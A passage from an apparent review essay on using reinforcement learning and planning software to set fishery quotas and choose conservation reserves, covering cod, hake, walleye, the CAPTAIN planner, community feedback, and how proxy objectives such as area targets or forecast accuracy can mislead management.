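The training method was twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which trains one neural network to choose the quota and two others to estimate the total reward that will follow. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates because a single estimate tends to be too high for some quotas, and the first network would learn to choose those quotas. It also updates the first network less often than the other two so that their estimates can settle.

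The program was not given the growth equation. Over 100 simulated runs, its total catch was indistinguishable from that of the optimal rule. It stopped all fishing when the stock was below the right level, as the optimal rule does, but left slightly more fish than necessary when the stock was large. Large stocks were rare in the simulations, so it had little training on them.

This result shows that the method works on an easy problem. It does not improve on a rule from 1979, and it depends on the program being given the exact size of the stock. The simple stock from the first section has 600 tonnes before the harvest and should keep 500. If the assessors were as wrong as they were about cod, they would report 1,000 tonnes. A manager using constant escapement would then set a quota of 500 tonnes and leave 100. One who always takes a sixth of the estimated stock would set a quota of 167 tonnes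 and leave 433. A program that had perfectly learned the textbook rule could therefore have done more damage to cod than the official target did.

### Argentine hake and a tipping point

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared their program with real managers by giving it stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell steeply in those years, but catches fell only slowly. The program would have set quotas well below the actual catches and, as the decline continued, closed the fishery until the stock recovered.

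The researchers say they cannot know whether the program's quotas would have led to a recovery. The comparison also favours the program because its stock figures came from a database published in 2020, while managers in 1990 had only the estimates of the time. The program had learned something very close to constant escapement, so a manager applying Reed's rule with a pocket calculator would have recommended much the same cuts. The hake example is therefore good evidence that following a sensible rule beats what managers did, but weaker evidence that the rule has to come from AI.

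The other example has no known solution. An ecosystem is in a good state while an outside pressure, such as temperature, slowly worsens. When the pressure passes about 0.215 on the model's scale, the ecosystem collapses to a poor state, and it recovers only if the pressure falls back to 0.165. Each year a manager can pay to reduce the pressure. Doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and the reward is the benefit from the ecosystem minus this cost.

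The researchers compared the trained program with a manager who spends just enough each year to cancel that year's deterioration. This keeps the pressure at its starting value of 0.19, close enough to the tipping point that random shocks eventually push most runs past it. The program spent heavily at the start to move the system away from the tipping point, and it was ahead of the manager by about the 200th step. When a run passed the tipping point, the program usually spent enough to bring the ecosystem back.

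In three of the 100 runs, the ecosystem fell so far that the program stopped paying to rescue it. That may well be the best choice given the reward, for the same reason that Clark's owner might sell the last fish, but a conservation agency might still find it unacceptable. The researchers also compared the program with a weak rival. They did not test a manager who first moved the ecosystem to a safer level and then held it there, which might have done nearly as well.

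### When several species interact

A stronger argument for training is that real fisheries are too complicated for textbook rules. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, using four simulated fisheries. They compared a trained policy with two rules, constant escapement and constant mortality. Constant mortality means catching the same share of the stock every year, which is closer to what most US fisheries do. They tuned both rules by trying many values and keeping the best.

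| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species near a tipping point | The trained policy rediscovered constant escapement; constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the strategies did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The trained policy did best, then constant mortality |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | The trained policy kept its lead |

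In the three-species fisheries, a predator eats two competing species. The trained policy works like constant escapement, except that the amount of fish it leaves of each species depends on how abundant the others are. When the predator becomes scarce, the policy cuts fishing on its prey and the predator recovers. The fixed rules cannot do this, and most of their failures came from the predator nearly dying out. A manager could make constant mortality safer by fishing less, but would lose a good deal of catch.

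The reward was also broader than in the earlier work. If any species fell below 5% of the scale's maximum, the run ended and the program lost 100/t points, where t is the year. The penalty was therefore 100 points in year 1 but only one point in year 100, equal to a few years' catch. The program also lost all later catches when a run ended, but few remained near the end of the 200 years. An agency that wanted the species to survive after year 200 would need a different penalty.

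Another flaw was that, in the single-species fishery, the learned policy fished hard at some very low stock levels, where it should not have fished at all. In a real fishery, mistakes would matter most at those levels. The researchers think this error is left over from early training, when crashes were common and a program about to lose the stock gained by catching what remained. Later runs almost never reached such low levels, so training did not correct it.

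To check that their result did not depend on the parameter values they had chosen, the researchers varied the biological parameters at random. In the strongest test, the values typically changed by about 20%, and occasionally by up to about 60%, and the trained policy kept its advantage over constant escapement. But the researchers retrained the policy for each new set of parameters. The test therefore shows that the method works for many different fisheries, but not that a policy trained on a wrong model of a fishery would work when used in that fishery.

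### Walleye in Alberta

*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to real management. It covers about 30 lakes in Alberta, where the province limits the catch of walleye, a popular sport fish. Carl Walters, one of the three critics of 1993, co-wrote it. The study simulated fish of 20 ages. In the simulation, a normal number of young fish survive in most years, but in about one year in forty, 10 to 30 times as many survive. The simulated managers had to judge the size of the stock from a net survey with an error of about 10%.

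The researchers tried three objectives. When the objective was total catch, a trained policy scored about 250, and an ordinary rule with three computer-tuned numbers scored 253. Catching a constant 13% scored 237, and a version of Canada's default precautionary rule scored 229. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. When the objective was steady catches, training again gave no advantage over simple rules, though the default rule did about 9% worse than the best. *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a briefing on the project from the Quantitative Fisheries Center, reports that training could not beat the classic solutions for these simpler goals.

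The exception was trophy fishing, where only fish older than ten years count. A policy that also used the average weight of the fish scored about 30% higher than any rival. Between harvests, it allowed no fishing while a huge generation grew up. It then took as much as three quarters of the catchable fish in a year. This was the largest gain from training, but the objective doesn't reward having some fishing every year, which the people who buy licences for these lakes would probably want.

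No fishery is known to set its catch limits with a policy trained in this way. At the time of the study, Alberta's managers still set limits from indicators based on autumn net surveys. Forestry research is no further along. *BoreaRL* (2025), which trains programs to choose the density and mix of trees in northern forests, is also a simulator. Ordinary rules are also improving. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) finds, for three stocks, that rules that adapt to changing productivity can protect the stock better in poor periods and allow larger catches in good ones. A trained policy therefore has to outperform these newer rules, not just the ones that failed for cod.

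### Learning while managing

Environmental agencies already use adaptive management to act under uncertainty. They monitor the result of each decision, learn from it and adjust. In the formal version, managers start with several models of the ecosystem, update the probability of each as data arrive, and calculate the best action. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, argue that this calculation becomes impossible for realistic problems, so agencies simplify the problem until they can solve it. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, managers of a hydropower dam had data on many species, water temperature, recreation and revenue, but the formal model reduced all of this to three possible river states and four ways of releasing water.

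Reinforcement learning could help because a program can practise in many simulators instead of relying on a short list of models. It can learn a policy that does reasonably well in all the simulators, even if nobody knows which is most accurate. It can also handle far more kinds of data and more possible actions. With good enough records, it can learn from past decisions without a simulator, as researchers have done with hospital treatments for sepsis, but few ecosystems have records of that quality.

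Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained in one simulator rarely copes with even small changes, and may come to depend on details as trivial as the units of measurement or the length of a run. They also expect managers would often stop a program from learning once it was managing real fish or rivers. A frozen policy still reacts to each year's survey, but it no longer learns from its mistakes, which is the purpose of adaptive management.

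### Left-out species and the real sea

The main objection to rewarding a program for its harvest is that the reward gives no weight to other species. Even a conservation objective can have this flaw. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish that otters eat. Both are at risk of extinction. Programs rewarded for the sum of the two populations tended to increase the dominant species and neglect the weaker one.

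Lapeyrolerie and colleagues themselves ask what would happen if a chosen objective unexpectedly caused damage. Quotas set by people often have the same problem, since a catch limit based on one stock's maximum yield ignores whatever eats that fish. Designers can partly address the problem by changing the reward. In the three-species fisheries, a penalty for near-extinction protected a predator that nobody was fishing, and in the otter study, steering the programs towards an objective that favours the worse-off species kept the smaller population higher. However, changing the reward in these ways protects only species included in the simulator.

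The other objection is that a policy that succeeds in a simulator may fail at sea. Boettiger's group replies that agencies already choose their harvest rules by testing them in simulations, so training a program lets them try more rules without changing what they rely on. Chapman and colleagues add that training across varied simulators should narrow the gap between simulated and real results. Both replies are reasonable, but the cod collapse shows how varied the simulators would have to be. A policy trained on the northern cod of the 1980s would have needed simulations of years in which natural causes killed nine fish in ten, and the recent records gave no reason to include such years.

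People would also still produce the stock estimate. For the 2026 cod assessment, scientists left out the tagging data collected since 2020 because they conflicted with surveys and reported catches, for reasons nobody yet knows. Even without those data, the estimate of 542,000 tonnes has a 95% interval from 423,000 to 696,000. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, warn that optimistic assessments lead directly to excessive catch limits. A program that takes the estimate as its input has no protection against this unless its training included errors of the same kind and size.

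Finally, a government can ignore a program's advice as easily as a scientist's. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* argues that political and bureaucratic interference in the Canadian department's science undermined its efforts to sustain fish stocks. In 1989, the department's existing target implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. A trained policy might have recommended a similar catch, and the official limit could still have been 235,000 tonnes.

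## The view that the main question is who chooses the objective

When a government sets a catch limit far above the one its own target implies, as Canada did for cod in 1989, people can at least compare the two numbers. A choice that a developer makes while designing a program is harder to see. If the developer decides to reward the program by tonnes of fish, every quota it proposes depends on that decision, even if no minister or fishing villager discussed it.

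Chapman, Scoville, Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger make this case in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy*. Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger also helped build the fishery programs described above, so the criticism comes partly from developers. The paper borrows three kinds of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes:

- Decision-making power is the ability to make other people comply. Here it belongs to whoever writes the reward and puts the resulting policy into practice.
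- Agenda-setting power is control over which options anyone considers, such as the possible forms of the reward and the simulator.
- World-making power is the ability to shape what people take for granted, for example that a fishery consists of a number of fish and a quota.

Before an AI system can help manage a fishery, someone has to decide how to describe the state of the fishery, which actions the system can consider and what counts as success. Developers of a chess program face none of these choices, because the rules of chess fix the positions, the legal moves and what counts as winning.

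### A fishery and a planet

The paper compares Lapeyrolerie's fishery program with a climate program from *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019).

| | Fishery | World climate (simpler version) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Size of one fish stock | Carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, knowledge of renewable energy |
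| Actions | Any yearly quota up to twice the largest stock the water can support | A carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy, both, or neither |
| Reward | Fish caught | Distance from limits that the world should not cross |

The program's model of the fishery does not include people. Suppose one harvest rule averages 100 tonnes a year but closes the fishery one year in five, while a gentler rule averages 95 tonnes and never closes it. The program selects the first rule because its average catch is higher. A company with boats in other waters can wait out a closed year, but a village that depends on this stock may lose its boats and its buyers. The fish are safe under both rules, and an engineer checking the program would find nothing wrong.

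Designers could describe the same fishery differently. The state could include the rest of the ecosystem or the people who make their living from it, and the actions could be temporary closures of particular areas instead of a quota. The agency still decides who gets which share of a quota, but the program's choice of closures partly determines who gets to catch what, because each closure does the most harm to the boats that usually fish there.

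The climate program acts as a single decision-maker for the whole world. Its goal is to keep atmospheric carbon below a ceiling and world economic output above $40 trillion a year, about $5,000 per person at today's population. Since the model contains only the world total, it gives the same score to a future in which rich countries take all the growth and one in which poor countries catch up. It also cannot recommend a ban on new coal plants or payments from rich countries to poor ones, because neither is on its list of actions. A climate projection does not need such a list, but this program does, and *Power and accountability* warns that companies have a financial interest in what goes on it.

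Strnad and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They used limits because maximising welfare can lead to policies that are neither sustainable nor safe, and they note that the target in existing climate-economy models often depends on the developers. They also wanted to use the program to explore possible policies, not to make real decisions. But a ministry that followed the program's advice would also be adopting those limits.

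### Right for one group and wrong for another

The company and the village have different true goals, so they rank the two harvest rules in opposite orders. Any objective that scores one rule above the other is therefore misspecified for either the company or the village, and better engineering cannot change that.

The other two views differ here. Russell and others who fear capable optimisers worry about objectives that fail to capture what people want, and expect the harm to grow with the system's power. But even a weak program that does exactly what its designers intended can harm the village. Supporters of trained systems compare them with human managers on an agreed measure, such as total catch. The village disputes that measure, so evidence that a program beats today's managers on it does not answer the complaint.

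A weakness of this view is that giving people more say does not guarantee a better result for nature. A government answerable to voters set the excessive cod limit of 1989, and fishing communities might also have chosen a high limit to protect jobs.

*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* also accepts that powerful people defined environmental problems to suit themselves long before reinforcement learning. The technique gives developers influence too, and it produces policies that outsiders find hard to question. Anyone can understand and dispute a rule to leave 500 tonnes of fish in the water, but a neural network doesn't contain a readable rule like that. Agencies can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, one that wanted only the largest total catch from Alberta's walleye lakes could use the simple tuned rule without reducing the catch.

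### Who owns the data and the software

Private companies already hold some of the largest environmental data sets, such as Planet Labs' satellite images. They also build tools, such as Google's Earth Engine, that many researchers use to analyse public images. The paper warns that agencies will come to depend on these platforms when they design policy. Elected officials would still make the final decision, but a company would have shaped their options. This warning is about the future, since the paper describes reinforcement learning in environmental policy as mostly proposed rather than in use, and it reports no case of a company steering a decision in this way.

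If a stock collapsed after an agency followed a program's advice, the agency could blame the developer, and the developer could reply that nobody could have foreseen what the program would learn. To make someone answerable, the paper recommends:

- involving the people affected when designers choose the states, actions and reward, through interviews, group discussions and mapping exercises, and letting them audit the result;
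- keeping the data and code open, and documenting how developers trained and tuned the program, since training can cost too much for outsiders to repeat;
- working out with environmental lawyers, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for what.

The villagers could learn from published code that the reward is total catch, but they would need a record of the design process to learn whether anyone had considered rewarding steady catches and, if so, why they rejected the idea.

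### When many managers rely on the same system

A developer's choice of objective has wider effects when many managers adopt it. In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), Galaz, Centeno and colleagues examine risks that spread through connections between people, machines and ecosystems. They counted 1,114 companies developing AI, sensors or robots for farming, forestry and aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent of the three sectors.

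Shared software matters because it can lead many agencies to make the same error. Suppose 100 agencies manage stocks of equal size, and each independently sets its catch about 20% too high or too low. Their errors mostly cancel, so the total catch is typically off by only about 2%. If they all use one program that sets catches 20% too high, the total is off by 20% and every stock is overfished at the same time. Fleets then have no healthy stock to fish while the overfished ones recover.

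Galaz and colleagues describe several ways such errors could arise. Software designed for a large farm with plenty of data may give a small farm harmful advice. In a discussion paper from the same year, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, they report that forest and carbon models developed in Australia caused controversy in Indonesia, partly because they were designed for different conditions. Users can also use a working tool for a different purpose. Precision equipment can save fertiliser, for example, but many farmers have used it to apply more nitrogen in the hope of a larger harvest.

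Software built to maximise the yield of one crop could also encourage larger and simpler farms, with fewer of the species that help an ecosystem survive a drought or a new pest. Farms using the same software would then all have this weakness. Seed and machinery suppliers that become data companies could also lock farmers into bad contracts or charge some of them more than others.

Most of this evidence concerns what could happen. The researchers say it will be hard to measure whether AI makes landscapes simpler, because many other forces also simplify them. Five years later, *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) reviewed 125 papers and still found no consensus on the risks. One of its proposed remedies is to build biodiversity goals into the systems.

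### Which ecological goals

That remedy requires someone to choose the goals. *Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025) defines the environmental alignment problem as how to make AI systems' behaviour consistent with the health of the biosphere, including but not limited to people. The paper distinguishes this problem from AI's energy use. It raises, but does not answer, the questions of which goals systems should serve, how to build those goals in, and how to correct course.

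One answer is the "Earth alignment" principle, which Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) summarises. Under this principle, AI should speed up, or at least not obstruct, the move to sustainable production and consumption. It should also be fairly available without concentrating power, and support social trust and reliable information. *Biospheric AI* (2024) goes further and argues that AI should care for the well-being of the whole planetary system rather than just one species.

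Neither principle is specific enough to serve as a reward. For example, a hydropower dam can replace a coal plant but also block migrating fish. Earth alignment favours both lower emissions and more biodiversity, so a designer would still have to decide how much harm to fish to accept for a given cut in emissions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that good principles may not be enough, because developers work in an economy organised around endless growth and may train AI to pursue it.

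### Learning the objective from people

Instead of choosing the weights themselves, designers could try to learn them from the people affected. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose this for their planning program CAPTAIN. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots, turns people's judgements into part of the reward. The proposal has five steps:

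1. Planners give CAPTAIN data on species, threats, climate and costs, often for a region much larger than the one where people will give feedback.
2. CAPTAIN trains on its usual reward and produces a first map of priorities.
3. Language models play the parts of local officials, community representatives and others. Their invented feedback shows whether the software can handle contradictory answers and how much feedback it takes to change the map.
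4. Real communities, landowners and other groups review the map in workshops, citizens' juries or surveys.
5. The software converts their feedback into numbers and trains again. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until people find a plan satisfactory.

In outline, the new reward is

R = R(ecological) + α × R(human),

where α (alpha) sets the weight of local preferences. At zero, the feedback has no effect. The researchers suggest trying many values to see what each side gains and loses.

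People can give feedback in three forms. They can mark places on a map, such as sacred sites or hunting grounds, which the software spreads into zones of penalty or reward. They can comment in words, which a language model turns into numbers. Or they can choose between two plans, A and B. For these choices, the software uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the plans scores a and b such that

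probability of choosing A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If 75 of 100 people choose A over B, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The gap would be the same even if the 75 barely cared and the other 25 stood to lose their hunting ground.

The first version of the proposal, *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs*, had no method for dealing with groups that disagree. The 2026 revision warns of elite capture, in which the loudest or easiest people to reach dominate the feedback. Giving vulnerable groups more weight would help, but a weighted average can still produce a compromise that satisfies nobody. The revision therefore learns a separate reward for each group and chooses the plan that is best for whichever group it serves worst, a rule called MaxMin. With three groups, the scores might be:

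| Plan | Fishers | Herders | Hunters | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

An average favours plan A, while MaxMin favours plan B.

### Whose feedback counts

MaxMin protects only the groups on a list that someone has to write. The researchers mention places shared by Indigenous hunter-gatherers, informal miners, fishers and extractive industries. If the list includes a mining company, the rule protects its interests as firmly as the hunter-gatherers'. The rule also does not account for disagreements between two villages listed as one group.

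The rule also needs scores that are comparable across groups, and people's choices between plans can't provide them. Adding 3 points to all of the hunters' scores would fit their choices equally well, but it would raise their scores in the table to 4 for plan A and 7 for plan B. The lowest score would then be 4 under plan A and 5 under plan B, and the hunters would no longer be the worst-served group under plan B. A larger shift could change which plan the rule picks. If people report scores directly, a group can exaggerate. Hunters who gave zero to every plan except their favourite would get that plan, provided everyone else rated it above zero.

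The opinions people give in a workshop are themselves a proxy for what they want. Silvestro and colleagues point out that opinions of a reserve depend on what people get in return, such as a share of tourism income or stronger property rights. Someone who votes against a reserve may therefore be objecting to the terms on offer. Feedback will also be sparse, and a planner that loses points only where people have objected could move its restrictions to places where nobody was consulted.

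The researchers address some of these problems. They want the software to offer several acceptable plans for people to debate, and neutral organisations such as charities or universities to run the process with open-source tools. They also say that the language models in step 3 must never replace real people, partly because commercial models contain little Indigenous knowledge. But nobody has yet tried the method with a real community, and three of the five researchers are affiliated with the company Captain Technologies. Whoever runs the process will still have agenda-setting power, because they will choose α, the groups and the form of the questions, although these choices are easier to publish and dispute than a neural network's weights.

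Animals and future generations cannot attend a workshop. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng object that training on human feedback leaves ecosystems and animal welfare out of the objective. CAPTAIN would avoid the most extreme form of this problem by keeping its ecological reward. A rare frog that no villager mentions would still count, but it would affect the plan less as α increases.

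## Does pursuing a proxy do worse than having no plan?

Arguments over who sets a planner's weights matter most if a poor objective does real damage. One way to measure that damage is to compare a planner that pursues a proxy with one that picks sites at random. Random selection favors no kind of place, so its reserves are a fair sample of the region. A planner with a bad objective can do worse if it consistently picks the places where protection helps least.

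Silvestro and colleagues made this comparison in the 2022 study that introduced CAPTAIN. Their "no plan" case still included protection, since it meant spending the whole budget on randomly chosen reserves.

### How CAPTAIN works

CAPTAIN learns in a simulated region that could represent a country, an island or a coral reef. The region is a grid of cells, each holding some number of individuals of each species, which die, get replaced and spread to other cells. Human disturbance and climate change both increase over time. Disturbance, such as logging or trawling, raises death rates and lowers the number of individuals a cell can hold, and it hurts some species more than others. Climate change kills individuals where conditions no longer suit their species, so ranges shift.

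At each step, the program surveys the region and buys one block of 25 cells to protect, until the budget runs out. Protection immediately cuts disturbance in the block to a low level and keeps it there, but it does not affect the climate. Blocks with more human disturbance cost more.

A small neural network chooses the block. Its inputs for each block include the cost, the number of rare species, and the number of species that no existing reserve covers. To train it, the software makes slightly altered copies of the network, runs a whole simulation with each, and shifts the network towards the copies that received more reward.

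The user chooses the reward, which can be the number of surviving species, their total commercial value, or the number of cells protected.

### Three objectives against random choice

Silvestro and colleagues trained a policy on each of these rewards and averaged the results over 250 simulations with the same budget but different species, climates and patterns of disturbance. Compared with random choice, the species policy cut losses by 26% and the commercial policy cut them by 10.9%. The area policy protected 27.6% more cells than random choice but lost 13.6% more species.

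Those are averages, and the results varied widely. The species policy beat random choice in 97.2% of the simulations. Under the area policy, extinctions varied so much between simulations that the difference from random choice is not statistically significant. The test therefore provides no evidence that maximising area saves more species than choosing at random, and only weak evidence that it saves fewer.

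The area policy protected 27.6% more cells than random choice but saved fewer species on average, so each of its cells must have saved, on average, more than 22% fewer species. The policy protected more cells by buying the cheapest blocks, which in this simulator are the ones that people disturb least. Since a reserve helps by removing disturbance, those blocks probably had the least to gain.

### An example with four cells

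Suppose a planner has 6 units of money and can choose from these cells:

| Cell | Cost | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 2 | moss, pipit |
| Plateau | 2 | moss, pipit |
| Scree | 2 | moss, lizard |
| Valley | 4 | frog, heron, orchid |

A planner that maximises area buys the ridge, the plateau and the scree for 6. These three cells hold only three species in total, because their species overlap. The valley and any one of the other cells also cost 6 and together hold five species.

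A random planner goes through the cells in random order and buys each one it can still afford. Half the time it reaches the valley with enough money left to buy it, and ends up with two cells and five species. Otherwise it buys the three cheap cells. It averages 2.5 cells and four species, so the area planner gets more land but fewer species than random choice.

A planner that added up the entries on each cell's species list would also leave out the valley, because the three cheap cells have six entries in total, while the valley and one other cell have five. The planner has to count each species only once, even if it appears in several cells. CAPTAIN learned to do something like this. In one simulation, it did not just pick the blocks with the most species, yet its ten blocks together held more species than any of 10,000 random sets of ten.

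Even that count is a proxy for survival. In the same simulation, 447 species lived in at least one reserve but only 421 survived, because reserves could not protect species from climate change.

### Better surveys or a better objective

The study also varied the surveys while keeping the reward for saving species. The 26% figure comes from a policy with a full and accurate count of every species at every step. A policy that instead used lists of which species were present, with errors typical of volunteer surveys, still lost 24.9% fewer species than random choice. A policy with a single perfect survey at the start lost only 20% fewer, because the region keeps changing and the survey goes out of date. That policy beat random choice in 91.2% of simulations, compared with 97.2% for both kinds of repeated survey.

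In these simulations, the objective mattered far more than data quality. Volunteers' errors and missing counts lowered performance by about one percentage point. Changing the reward from species to area lowered it by almost 40 points, even though the area policy used full surveys at every step.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulator records exactly which species have died out, so the researchers could score every policy on the true goal. No agency can do that for a real forest, where many species have not been named and people have goals besides preserving species.

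Protection also works perfectly in the simulator. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) cites an assessment of more than 160,000 reserves on land, of which 73% lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. Fewer than 7% of protected and conserved areas have reported any assessment of how well their management works. If reserves on expensive, heavily used land fail more often than remote ones, the simulation overstates the value for money of buying that land.

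The area policy was also an extreme case, because it pursued a single number and nobody checked its choices. Real planners look at maps and consult ecologists and local people. A proposed version of CAPTAIN would add local people's views to the reward. An official would probably notice a plan made up entirely of bare rock, but officials also have targets to meet and may find it hard to turn down a plan that meets them cheaply.

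### Against existing software, and on real maps

Many conservation planners use Marxan, a program that looks for the cheapest set of sites that meets given targets, such as 10% of every species' range. Silvestro and colleagues compared it with CAPTAIN at the same budget. When both programs bought all their reserves at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of the simulations, and its losses were 9.2% lower on average. When they bought one block at a time, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 77.2% of the simulations, and its losses were 18.5% lower.

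The researchers then applied CAPTAIN to Madagascar, using maps of 1,517 tree species that grow nowhere else. The budget could protect at most a tenth of the island, and the target was to cover at least a tenth of each species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of 50 runs, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. CAPTAIN's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and they had to add a budget limit to Marxan, which normally minimises cost instead. The Madagascar result measures coverage on a map, so it does not show that any trees would survive.

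In *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025) used simulations to compare other proxies for success. They conclude that the simple metrics companies often report can bring much smaller benefits to nature than more comprehensive ones.

The 2026 restoration study by Silvestro and colleagues tested carbon as a proxy on real data for about 3,800 tree and shrub species in the Atlantic Forest. All the policies restored the same number of squares, so buying cheap land was not enough for a policy to score well.

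| Reward, apart from cost | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species found in no restored square |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54–59 | 3–16 |
| Biodiversity only | 30–37 | 2–8 |

The carbon-only policy missed species because many trees at risk of extinction are small or slow-growing and add little to a carbon score. It was still better than doing nothing, since it lowered some species' risk of extinction in the study's simulations. A proxy that overlaps with the true goal can do some good while missing most of what a better objective would achieve.

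*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied CAPTAIN to data on 583 marine species around New Zealand, using a new reward that compares the planner's choices with random ones. A chosen cell earns points only if its ecological value is above the average of the cells still available, so a planner that picks at random scores about zero.

In the model's projections, 60 species would be critically endangered without protection, and every trained version cut this to five or six. Buying 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000 helped endangered species more than the new training method, although the new method took about a third of the computing time. The researchers also trained a version only on the worst quarter of outcomes, hoping it would cope better with bad luck. This brought no clear benefit, since all ten simulated patterns of disturbance left the species in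 the same risk categories. The disturbances were too mild to show how a plan would hold up in a severe marine heatwave. Each version was also trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

### The target of 30% by 2030

Governments set an area target of their own in the Kunming-Montreal framework, agreeing to protect at least 30% of land and sea by 2030. Like the 2020 target, it sets conditions on the quality of reserves, but the percentage gets most of the attention.

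Coverage was about 20% of land and 10% of the sea in September 2026, according to Campaign for Nature, which lobbies for the target. The group also reports that only 14% of threatened species have enough protected habitat. Current commitments would raise coverage to 26% of land and 12% of the sea by 2030, according to a United Nations progress report cited in *'We're not moving fast enough'* (Casey, 2026). In November 2026, countries agreed on a plan to speed up their work, according to *COP17 Signals Commitment to Protect Nature, but Finance and Implementation Lag* (World Resources Institute, 2026).

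A deadline four years away and little money make it attractive to meet a 30% land protection target with land that nobody wants. Berkeley Lab (2023) describes a modelling study in which half of 384 regions could reach 30% by protecting only land unsuited to farming. That land may not be where the most threatened species live.

Governments have long tended to put reserves on steep, remote land. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries. Protected land was steeper in 107 countries and gentler in 25. It was farther from roads in 108 countries and closer in 26. The pattern for farmland was weaker and not statistically significant. Reserves were also less likely to be in species-rich regions in 80 countries and more likely in 50, so on that measure many governments did worse than if they had chosen land at random.

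Colombia's reserves are one exception. They are high, steep and far from roads, yet they contain more species-rich land than chance would predict, according to *Representation of Global and National Conservation Priorities by Colombia's Protected Area Network*. Protecting remote land can be a good choice where rare species live on it, or where a road is likely to reach it later.

Remote reserves can also look more effective than they are, because the forest inside a mountain reserve, for example, might have survived without protection. A second study by Joppa and Pfaff, *Global protected area impacts* (2010), accounted for this by comparing protected land with similar unprotected land. Compared with no protection, reserves reduced the loss of natural vegetation in 75% of countries. But in about 80% of countries, the estimated effect was at most half of what a simpler comparison suggested.

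### What a better objective would cost

Venter, Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity*, estimated the cost of choosing protected areas to cover threatened species instead of just to reach an area target. They measured cost as the farm income that countries would give up. They used the planning software Marxan to work out how countries could meet the earlier target of protecting 17% of land, and counted how many of 4,118 threatened birds, mammals and amphibians would have enough of their range protected. Enough meant the whole range for species with tiny ranges and a tenth of the range for widespread ones.

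| Plan | Yearly cost | Additional species covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest land in each country | $4.9 billion | 249 |
| Cheapest land, with 17% of every ecological region | $24.8 billion | 264 |
| Some weight on threatened species | $7.4 billion | 1,245 |
| Full coverage of threatened species | $42.5 billion | 3,515 |

Putting some weight on species covers five times as many additional species as the cheapest plan, for one and a half times the cost. Each additional species costs about $6 million a year, against $20 million under the cheapest plan. A proxy that sounds closer to the goal can still work poorly, as the second row shows. Spreading reserves evenly over ecological regions costs five times as much as the cheapest plan and covers only 15 more species, because many threatened species live in small areas that an even spread can miss.

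These figures measure overlap between maps and do not predict extinctions. Venter and colleagues did not compare their plans with random placement, so their study does not show whether the cheapest plan is worse than no plan. Their results show that planners can avoid most of the problem without AI, since Marxan produced the better plan once its objective included threatened species.

Keeping cost in the objective can also leave some species underprotected. In Antarctica, remote sites are more expensive to reach. *Comprehensive and representative conservation planning for biodiversity of ice‐free Antarctica* reports that a plan that counted this cost failed to fully protect some emperor penguins, mites and lichens. A plan that treated every site as equally expensive covered all the species groups but needed about three times as many sites.

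## Does a more accurate forecast lead to better management?

Forecast accuracy is a proxy for good management, as hectares are a cruder proxy for species saved. It seems much safer as an objective because a manager who knows what will happen should be able to choose well. But researchers judge AI weather models, fish-stock models and ecological forecasts by how closely they match what happens, while the true goal is a good outcome, such as a healthy stock and a large catch. For example, *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) describes a forecasting challenge run by the National Ecological Observatory Network in the United States, which compares entries with simple reference models.

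Carl Boettiger, whose group trained the fishery programs described earlier, used simulations to test whether the more accurate model leads to better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) describes two fisheries in which the more accurate model led to much worse decisions. In a forecast trap, fish stocks and income decline while the manager grows more confident in the model.

### Bass, cormorants and herring

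In the first simulation, three species of herring compete with one another, and striped bass and cormorants eat all three. The manager wants plenty of cormorants and good catches of bass and herring. Cormorants get half the weight in the objective, and the two catches get a quarter each. The manager decides at the start how hard to fish for bass and for herring, and cannot change this later. The manager can count bass and cormorants but not herring.

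Two models fit the limited historical records, and both treat the three herring species as one. Model A has the right food web. Model B leaves out the fact that bass eat herring and oversimplifies the link between cormorants and herring.

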